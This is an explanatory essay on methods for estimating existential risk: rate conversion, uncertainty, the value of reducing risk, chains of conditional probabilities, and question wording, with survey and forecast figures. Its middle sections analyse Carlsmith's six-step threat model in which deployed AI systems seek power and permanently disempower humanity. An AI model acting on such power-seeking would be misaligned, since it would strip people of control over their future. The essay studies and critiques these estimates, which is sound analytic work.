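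Many people convert a yearly risk to a risk per century by multiplying it by 100. This works well enough when the result is small, as with Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, where it gives 10% instead of 9.5%. It fails for larger risks. The top of Hellman's range for nuclear war, 1 in 200 a year, comes to 39% over a century, but multiplying gives 50%. For a rate of 2% a year, multiplying gives 200% instead of 87%.

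Small disagreements about a yearly rate become much larger over long periods. If one person estimates a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per year and another estimates 0.2%, their risk figures for next year differ by a factor of two, but their implied chances that humanity survives 10,000 years differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

### Aird's database

Aird (2020) collected published figures for existential risk in a public spreadsheet. According to CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosted Beard and colleagues' work, the spreadsheet combines the studies they had reviewed with estimates from elsewhere, and anyone can add to it. Aird explains the reasons for it in the accompanying post, *Database of existential risk estimates*. Although the 2008 survey had only 13 participants, Aird recalls it as a factor in a change of career and thinks it has plausibly influenced many other people.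 Aird expected people to rely on Ord's table in the same way, and hoped that a wide spread of figures would reduce the influence of any one of them. Aird also warns in the post that estimates in this field are often "little more than quick guesses", and adds in notes last updated in 2023 that many of the people who produced the figures had probably seen one another's.

A copy of the spreadsheet from May 2020 restates the figures for total risk as yearly and hundred-year rates:

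| Who and when | Original figure | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 17% in 100 years, existential catastrophe | 0.19% | 17.0% |
| Survey of specialists, 2008 | 19% by 2100, extinction | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| Leslie, 1996 | At least 30% in 500 years, extinction | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| Rees, 2003 | 50% by 2100, end of present civilisation | 0.71% | 51.1% |
| Wells, 2009 | 0.3–0.4% a year, extinction | 0.35% | 29.6% |
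| Simpson, 2016 | 0.2% a year, global catastrophe | 0.20% | 18.1% |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | 1% this century, existential catastrophe | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2019 | 1% by 2100, extinction | 0.01% | 1.2% |

Ord's yearly rate is 0.19% here because the sheet starts from a rounded 17%. The sheet leaves out Stern's figure because it "was not actually meant as an estimate". It also lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that the risk is probably at least 25%, but Bostrom gave no period, so the conversion formula returns an error.

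The rows in the sheet describe different events, so averaging them is misleading even after conversion to a common period. The mean of all the rows is 18.2% a century, but it falls to 13.5% without Rees's figure, which concerns the survival of civilisation.

### What an average rate hides

Conversion also spreads the risk evenly over the period. Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% a century only if each century is equally dangerous. If nearly all the danger lay in the first, the figure for this century would be close to 30%.

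The same problem arises within a century. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10% over the next hundred years and expects all of it to fall in the decade when AI first surpasses people. The average is about 0.1% a year, but the rate is about 1% a year in that decade and zero in the other nine. A government that used the average to plan for the dangerous decade would understate the risk tenfold.

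*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to critics of work on the distant future, distinguishes "state risks" from "transition risks" and credits the distinction to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Humanity faces a state risk, such as an asteroid impact or nuclear war, for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, so the total risk grows with time. It faces a transition risk while passing from one condition to another, and the danger may be over once the transition is complete. A constant yearly rate suits state risks, but applying one to a transition risk counts the same danger every year, though humanity may face it only once.

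Asking for probabilities by several dates recovers some of the lost information. Suppose a judge gives 4% for catastrophe within 20 years and 6% within 100 years. The risk in the last 80 years, given survival through the first 20, is

1 − 0.94 / 0.96 = 2.1%

This is 0.20% a year for the first 20 years and 0.03% a year afterwards. The single figure of 6% would have given 0.06% a year throughout, which is too low by a factor of three at first and too high by a factor of two later.

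A modeller with forecasts for several dates may still need further assumptions to derive a yearly rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, and converts them into an annual "peril rate", the extra risk of death that dangerous new biotechnology brings. Some forecasters thought humanity might die out, or AI might transform the world, well before 2100. Their pandemic forecasts therefore cover fewer years of ordinary life than the dates suggest, so the yearly rate in those years must be higher. The paper corrects for this by assuming a constant yearly chance that present conditions end, but acknowledges that the superforecasters probably did not believe the chance was constant.

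### When nobody knows the rate

So far each calculation has used a single rate, as if someone knew it. Suppose instead that a judge thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 0.2% a year and an even chance that it is zero. The average is 0.1%, the same as Stern's figure. The chance of surviving n years is

S = 0.5 × 0.998^n + 0.5 × 1

Over a century, the uncertain rate gives a 9.1% risk of extinction, close to the 9.5% from a fixed rate of 0.1% per year. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival is about one half under the uncertain rate, compared with 1 in 22,000 under the fixed rate.

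The reason is that survival is evidence about the rate. If humanity survives the next thousand years, which has only a 14% chance if the risk is 0.2% a year, the probability of that dangerous rate falls from 50% to 12% by Bayes' theorem. The judge's estimate of the risk for the following year then falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%, even though the world has not become any safer.

The economist Martin Weitzman found that the lowest plausible rate determines the average discount rate over long periods, as *The discount rate is not zero* explains. This is because nearly all of the chance of long-run survival comes from the possibilities with low rates. The reply to the critics applies this to Stern's figure, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18%. A fixed rate of about 0.017%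 a year gives the same chance of survival, and it is much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

A modeller who needs a risk for this century can therefore use the average rate with little error. For longer periods, the modeller needs the judge's full distribution over possible rates, especially the probability assigned to very low ones. In the example above, a judge who gave a zero rate a 1% chance instead of 50% would give humanity a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. That probability is also subjective, and probably harder to judge than the average rate.

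### A rate derived from survival

Evidence can narrow the range for natural hazards. The ceilings that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on the natural extinction rate, unlike Stern's 0.1%, come from a calculation that anyone can repeat. If they exclude any yearly rate μ that gives survival over t years a probability below p, the ceiling is

μ = −ln(p) / t

| Record | Years (t) | Threshold (p) | Ceiling per year | Ceiling per century |
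|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 10% | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 10% | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

Each ceiling depends on the length of the record and the threshold for how much luck to allow. A record ten times as long lowers the ceiling tenfold, while lowering the threshold from 10% to one in a million raises it only sixfold. The decision to count the whole genus therefore matters more than the choice of threshold.

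The same formula explains why Stern's team thought their own figure was high. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 10⁸⁷. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020) similarly calculates 1 in 10¹⁷⁴ for 0.2% a year. Its author doubts that such a rate could last, because nobody should be that sure of anything. A commenter objected that humanity's long survival limits only how high natural risk could be. Human activity could create a new, higher background rate, which might last until people either reduced it or died out.

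The commenter also suggested restating high figures as multiples of natural risk. If natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, a total of 0.2% a year means that human activity has multiplied the danger by at least 174. With the tightest ceiling on natural risk, Ord's total implies a factor of nearly 1,600. A judge may find it easier to argue for or against such a multiple than a bare 0.2%.

One objection is that only survivors can study their own survival. If anyone able to ask whether humanity has survived is bound to find that it has, this evidence has a probability of 1 whatever the extinction rate was, and Bayes' theorem leaves the prior unchanged. Thomas rejects this reasoning, but even if the tightest upper bound on natural risk were a hundred times too low, the corrected bound would be about 1% a century, far below Ord's estimate of total risk.

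### Constant risk and the value of reducing it

A modeller who has settled on a risk for this century must still choose one for the centuries after it if the model is to show what reducing the risk is worth. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on that choice. The simplest version, which Thorstad takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value v and the same risk r, and treats every catastrophe as extinction. The expected value of the future is

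V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% per century it is worth 999 such centuries.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does not change the risk in later centuries. We can derive the gain in three steps.

1. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr.
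2. Surviving is worth v for this century plus V for the later ones, and v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk for one century raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and the expected future after surviving is five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but the expected future is fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. A higher risk gives the action more to prevent but shortens the expected future proportionally.

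In this model, a high estimate of existential risk does not support the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable, although many people who put the risk at 1 in 6 or more make that claim and treat their estimate as support. The gain can never exceed v, the value of one century. A high estimate gives no more support if the reduction is measured in percentage points instead of as a fraction. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

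*High risk, low reward* also considers assumptions that make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5v. An action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of v. These gains are all modest, and all would be larger if the risk were lower.

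### The time of perils

The result changes if the risk later falls. Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" describes a stretch of history in which humanity has the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to manage that power. *High risk, low reward* models it as N centuries at a high risk r, followed by a permanent low risk s. The gain from cutting this century's risk by the fraction f becomes

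fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period, and it can be very large. For a risk of 20% a century, a cut of a tenth is worth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
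| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the risk never falls, the same cut is worth 0.1v. So the gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The risk in the bottom row is about equal to the tightest upper bound on the risk of natural extinction. Humanity would have to eliminate almost all the risk it has created to reach that level.

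The formula also shows when a high figure for this century strengthens the case for action. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is greatest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, raising r from 2% to 20% makes the second part of the gain about eight times larger. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same change makes that part about two thousand times smaller, because humanity is then very unlikely to reach safety whatever anyone does now. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of death each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

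Whether the risk will fall is a matter of judgement. Ord expects humanity to grow wiser and become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad thinks this account lacks detail and tests the part about unity. At least two nations hold more than 15% of the world's population, and many hold 5%. If each of these nations already cares about its own citizens, uniting the world would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty. The later risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. Thorstad is even more doubtful that voters who are impatient now would accept a government far more patient than they are.

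Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives more reason for hope. In it, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils but objects that the largest risks, from AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. A system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it, so Ord thinks developing one may be unwise. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay. These objections weaken the argument but do not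 show that the risk will stay high.

Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that AI itself might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats this possibility as important. It estimates a 5% or 10% chance that a friendly AI of this kind, settlements in space or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

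In Thorstad's model, even a small chance that risk will later fall sharply makes reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and will then either fall to 0.1% per century or stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 20v if the risk later falls and 0.1v if it stays high, where v is the value of one century. A judge who thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk will fall should value the cut at about 1.1v, eleven times its value if the risk were certain to stay high.

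A reader asked why the essay's author had chosen 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%. The alternatives would put the value of the cut at 0.2v and 10v respectively. The author replied that 5% was a subjective judgement, that 0.5% seemed clearly too low, and that even 10% might be too low.

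## Breaking a risk into steps

That 5% answers the whole question at once, so a reader who doubts it has no smaller claim to dispute. A judge can instead name the events that would have to happen one after another and give each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have already happened. For three events the probabilities combine as follows:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

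The formula holds whether or not the events influence one another, provided that each probability takes all the earlier steps into account.

A chain of steps is useful when the steps call for different knowledge. For example, judging how likely a nuclear war is takes different expertise from judging whether it would cause extinction. A chain also shows where two people disagree, and a judge who learns something about one step can often revise that step alone. A single overall number is usually better when a catastrophe could happen in many different ways, because a chain covers only one of them. It is also usually better when nobody can picture the world in which the later steps would happen. Organisers with enough time can ask for both and have each judge explain any difference between the two results.

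### Carlsmith's argument about AI

While working for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) built one of the most discussed chains in this field in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six steps, and each assumes all those before it. The chain concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what power over people would achieve. In the argument, people build such systems, lose control of some of them and permanently lose power to them by 2070. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (elifland, 2022) went through the same six steps with a deadline of 2100.

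| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 1.23 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 1.06 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 1.88 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 1.38 |
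| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 2.00 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Product | 5.1% | 34.9% | 6.8 |

Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates differ by at most a factor of two at each step, but their totals differ by a factor of nearly seven because the ratios between their estimates multiply across the steps. The third and fifth steps contribute most to this difference. Using Lifland's numbers for those two steps alone raises Carlsmith's total from 5% to 19%.

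Their reasons for these two steps can be debated. On the third step, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems, and expects liability and regulation to make companies wary of deploying them. Lifland compares controlling a much more capable system to a child having to hire an adult to run the child's company, and sees little hope in existing methods. On the fifth, Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. Lifland replies that few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to end human control.

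The different deadlines explain little of the gap. In an earlier review of the report, Lifland had answered for 2070 and reached 30%. That review is one of a dozen or so that Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Another is by Thorstad, whose model of the time of perils appeared in the previous section. Thorstad gave 75% to the first step and 98% to the last, both higher than Carlsmith's figures, but only 0.1% to the third and 0.5% to the fifth. The product of all the steps was about 1 in 4.5 million. Someone trying to bring Thorstad's and Lifland's estimates closer together would therefore know to discuss the third and fifth steps.

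Carlsmith describes the 5% as unstable, moving between 1% and 10% with mood and whichever considerations were most salient at the time. Using low or high values at every step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and drawing the inputs at random from ranges narrowed this only a little. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that put the total above 10%, without restating the six inputs.

A reader who now regards the first two steps as settled can set both to 100%, which gives 9.9%. But this assumes the other four numbers stay the same. If such systems arrive decades earlier than expected, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, so the third number may have to rise too.

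### Steps that depend on one another

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the contest into six stages, such as the first state votes and the period when weaker candidates drop out, and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but Silver later accepted that it was far too low. Titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between the stages.

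An invented example shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump's supporters were unusually loyal. If they were, he had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and if they were not, he had a 10% chance. His chance at the first stage was then 50%, just as Silver assumed. But his chance of surviving all six was

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%

Surviving the first stage would have been strong evidence of loyal support, raising his chance at the second stage to 82%. His chance at each later stage would have been about 90%. A forecaster who keeps 50% throughout assumes that success at one stage is no evidence of success at the next.

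Carlsmith warns that judges may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. By the fifth step in the table, for example, companies have deployed dangerous systems and nobody has prevented a trillion dollars of damage. Such a world probably has worse institutions, or harder technical problems, than the judge would otherwise expect. Someone who pictures today's institutions responding as competently as usual will set the probability of the fifth step too low.

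### Routes outside the chain

A chain of steps gives the probability of catastrophe by one route, and the total must include other routes. Carlsmith therefore calls the 5% a lower bound, even for catastrophes that power-seeking AI causes before 2070. Researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives, or someone might accidentally release a system that nobody had found attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these.

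The report's appendix makes it possible to work out the rough size of one of them. It compresses the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 35% is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, whether or not the incentives are strong. In the longer chain this chance is 40% if the incentives are strong, which has a probability of 80%. The two versions agree if the chance is 15% when the incentives are weak:

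0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35

If the last three steps are as likely as before, catastrophe without strong incentives adds 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.247, or about half a percentage point. The omission matters little here, but it would matter much more in a chain whose early steps were improbable and easy to bypass.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of long chains say that anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by splitting the path to it into enough steps. They call this the "multiple-stage fallacy", for which Carlsmith cites the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. People neglect correlations between steps and other routes to the same outcome. They also hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each added step tends to lower the final estimate. If six steps each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but a judge who never goes above 80% will get at most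 26%. With ten such steps, the right answer is 60%, but the judge will get at most 11%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose review put the risk at 65%, thought Carlsmith had hesitated in this way over the incentives to build planning systems. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Kokotajlo imagines someone in 1960 who refuses to put more than 90% on computers becoming useful in war, because they remember how hard it was to predict whether aircraft carriers would beat battleships. Kokotajlo replies that the question about computers was easy, unlike the one about carriers, and that the general difficulty of forecasting is no reason to avoid a high probability for an easy question.

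Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. Soares would also reverse the argument by listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. A judge's reluctance to give high probabilities would then raise the estimated risk instead of lowering it. For example, if survival needed six successes and a judge gave each an 80% chance, the estimated chance of catastrophe would be 74%.

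Carlsmith tried restating the six premises as reasons why things would go well, and again got about 95% for safety. This is a weak test of the objection, because the restated premises are the opposites of the originals, not a list of things that must go right. Carlsmith also admits to having grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Carlsmith defends chains by arguing that a direct forecast of the conclusion can hide how many things it requires, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Titotal makes a similar point about elections, where outsiders have to get through a long nomination contest. A forecaster who ignored this would have overrated earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, whose popularity soon faded. An extra requirement cannot make an outcome more likely, though one that is almost certain to be met will barely lower the product. The number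 of steps is therefore a poor reason to reject a chain. A critic should be able to name a step whose probability is too low given the steps before it, or a route that the chain leaves out.

The forecasting company Good Judgment surveyed 21 superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises and added a question about the fallacy. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the superforecasters' combined probabilities for the first three steps were higher than the original report's, with 80% for the first.

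Long chains also magnify ordinary error. If each of six inputs is too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of 11. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in the product would be nearer a factor of 2.7 (1.5 to the power √6). But a judge who is too cautious at one step is likely to be too cautious at the next, which makes the errors less likely to cancel.

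A judge's adjustments to the product can matter more than any of the steps. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) works through 11 claims, such as that AI with human-level general abilities is far off, all of which must be false for AI to destroy humanity. The product rose from 37.5% to 42.2% in a year, while the author's final estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%. In the first year, the author cut the product more than tenfold, partly because the silence of government officials seemed reassuring. A year later, the author dropped most of the reasons for that cut and averaged the product with a much lower figure from superforecasters. The same cut as in the first year would have reduced the new product to about 4%.

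### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Judging hazards separately can go wrong when one leads to another. SJ Beard, for instance, worries less that a pandemic will kill everyone than that it will cause social collapse in a nuclear-armed country and leave its weapons insecure. If nuclear war followed, people could count the catastrophe under either hazard.

Suppose that over a century there is a 0.5% chance of extinction from a pandemic alone, 0.5% from a nuclear war unconnected with any pandemic, and 0.5% from a nuclear war that a pandemic sets off. The total is 1.5%. If pandemic specialists count everything that begins with a pandemic, and nuclear specialists count everything that ends in nuclear war, each group will report 1% and the sum will be 2%. If each group leaves the mixed case to the other, the sum will be only 1%, even though everyone still agrees about the facts.

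Multiplying the chances of survival, as in the small model at the start, does not solve this. Two reported risks of 1% combine to 1.99%, because the formula subtracts only the small chance that two independent disasters both happen. Organisers can avoid the problem by telling judges to count each catastrophe under the event that started it, or by giving mixed cases a separate row. Beard thinks people who pool figures from uncoordinated studies can easily count such cases twice or miss them.

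The right way to count also depends on the decision. A government considering a programme to prevent pandemics should include the wars that pandemics would cause, and so should a government considering disarmament. Each government's figure is then 1%, but the two figures should not be added together because both include the same wars.

### Conditional trees

A chain like Carlsmith's starts from a theory of how a catastrophe would happen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people which nearer-term events would most change their minds about the risk. A conditional tree shows the probability of such an event, and the probability of the final outcome if the event happens and if it does not.

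Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, which counted as extinction in the study. They then named warning signs that might appear by successive dates, initially 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier sign had appeared, and its appearance had to substantially change the interviewee's estimate of the extinction risk. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

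Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose a shortlist using these answers and ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and eleven experts each answered a random selection of three or six.

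The researchers ranked the questions by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. If U is extinction and c is the warning sign, this share is

[H(U) − P(c) × H(U | c) − P(not c) × H(U | not c)] / H(U)

Here H measures uncertainty. For a probability p it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. The superforecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. Learning the answer would therefore remove, on average, 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction, even though the event is very unlikely.

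For the superforecasters as a group, this was the most informative question about 2030, with an average share of 3.6%. Their highest share overall, 6.3%, was for whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world then reducing the danger. The most informative question for the experts, at 14.7%, was whether 2070 would arrive without a highly capable AI system that also showed good signs of being safe. On average, the absence of such a system raised the experts' estimates of extinction risk but lowered the superforecasters'. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took its absence as a sign that nobody had built such capable AI at all.

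The researchers also asked the superforecasters to rate ten popular questions about AI from public forecasting sites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison favours the interview questions, because the researchers had picked most of them for high scores in the first round and the forecasting-site questions mainly for popularity. Several of the top scores also depend on one person. Without the superforecaster who put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, the leading question about 2030 would have scored about 0.5%.

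The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions begin to resolve. The expected changes may also be small. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried and sceptical participants in the institute's other project worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates most. The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and their forecasts implied that one of the best questions would narrow that gap by only about one point.

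## Wording the question and asking for very small probabilities

The participants in that project could compare their numbers because the organisers had told them exactly what to forecast. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, in which world output was below $1 trillion a year or fewer than one million people were alive. One reader found a case this definition missed. AI systems might kill billions of people, take control of nearly everything, and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, which could still support a huge population. Many people would call this an existential catastrophe, but neither output nor population would fall far enough to meet the definition.

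Public discussion of AI risk is usually much vaguer. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is unimpressed by the newly mainstream habit of making up a number and calling it P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Someone who says only "my P(doom) is 10%" could mean extinction this decade or a permanent dictatorship at any time. One of Harford's examples is more specific. In a tweet, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives a probability above 10% that AI kills all humans within a stated period.

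### What a question has to fix

Anyone who answers "What is your P(doom)?" must first decide what counts as doom, when it has to happen and what would have to cause it. An answerable version might read:

> What is the probability that, in some five-year period between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period? Count a death if it would probably not have happened without the actions of an AI system or someone's use of one. Include deaths in wars and epidemics that began this way. Assume that by the end of 2030 AI can match the best humans at most mental and physical work, and that governments and companies respond as you would expect them to.

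| What to fix | In the new question | What judges might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deaths | Loss of control, dictatorship or economic collapse |
| Severity | More than 10% of humanity within five years | Anything from a serious accident to extinction |
| Date | By the end of 2050 | This decade, this century or ever |
| Cause | AI systems or people using them | Only AI systems that disobey their owners |
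| Technology | AI matches the best humans by the end of 2030 | Each judge's own forecast of AI progress |
| Policy | Whatever response the judge expects | No new laws, or very strict ones |

Changing only the severity threshold in a question can turn a probable event into a remote one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In this wave, run in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same panel's figure for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 as 2%.

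The Delphi study of 272 experts described earlier used a threshold between these two. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause this much harm by 2030. LEAP's median expert gave 0.3% for the same date. A journalist could accurately call either result the experts' probability of an "AI catastrophe by 2030". The panels had different members, but the definitions probably explain most of the gap, since LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people.

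A numerical threshold can still mislead. Taken literally, the institute's 10% threshold counts everyone who dies during the five years, including people who would have died anyway. Nearly 4% of the world's population dies in that time even without a disaster, so a disaster would need to kill only about another 6% to reach the threshold. The question above avoids this by counting only deaths that AI causes.

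Forecasters may also picture a smaller loss than an extinction question specifies. The institute's 2022 tournament counted a fall to 5,000 people as extinction, which means losing 99.99994% of the population. Vasco Grilo, a reader replying to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of between 99% and 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000 survivors. Grilo suggested asking about several levels of loss between 10% and extinction, so that forecasters have to think about each further step.

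Judges also disagree about which deaths to attribute to AI. LEAP asked experts how likely a catastrophe is by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and the median expert gave 10% for one caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. Those who attributed most of the total to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw war and disease as large risks in their own right. The question therefore needs a rule for mixed cases, such as the release of a virus designed with AI, to avoid the double counting described earlier.

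Judges' answers also depend on what they assume about policy. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any event could kill 10% of humanity. Two judges with the same view of the technology can thus give very different numbers if they disagree about politics. Morris recommends asking how likely an event is under each of several possible policies. The answers are more useful to a government choosing between policies, though every judge must answer another question for each policy added.

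Precisely worded questions can also resolve in ways that surprise people. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Many people would call that a restriction on an AI release, but it did not meet the criterion because Anthropic had already released the models. Staff at forecasting sites such as Metaculus spend a lot of time anticipating cases like this, but the sites still often have to annul questions or settle disputes about them.

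### Forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

The same wave of LEAP shows how much an assumption about technology can change a forecast. The panel judged the risk of a global catastrophe from AI under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers and the figures the institute quotes without mentioning a scenario.

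| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario mentioned | 0.3% | 2% | – |

The institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than twelve.

The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. A judge who expects slow progress until then and a breakthrough in 2040 should count the danger from that breakthrough in the slow row, so this row doesn't measure the risk in a world where AI stays weak.

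A modeller who copies the 10% without its condition is assuming that rapid progress is certain. If the two scenarios were the only possible ones, the overall probability of a catastrophe C would be

P(C) = P(rapid) × P(C | rapid) + P(slow) × P(C | slow)

For 2050, an overall figure of 2% implies a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The figures for 2030 imply 24%. The close match may be partly luck, because intermediate scenarios are possible and a group's medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities should be. Still, a modeller can use the formula with a different chance of rapid progress; 60%, for example, would give 3.4% for 2050.

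The gap between the rows may come partly from factors other than speed. Rapid progress is probably more likely when companies are racing one another and governments hold back, and those conditions could raise the risk at any speed. The institute therefore says the scenarios only partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

### When a forecast of votes became a probability

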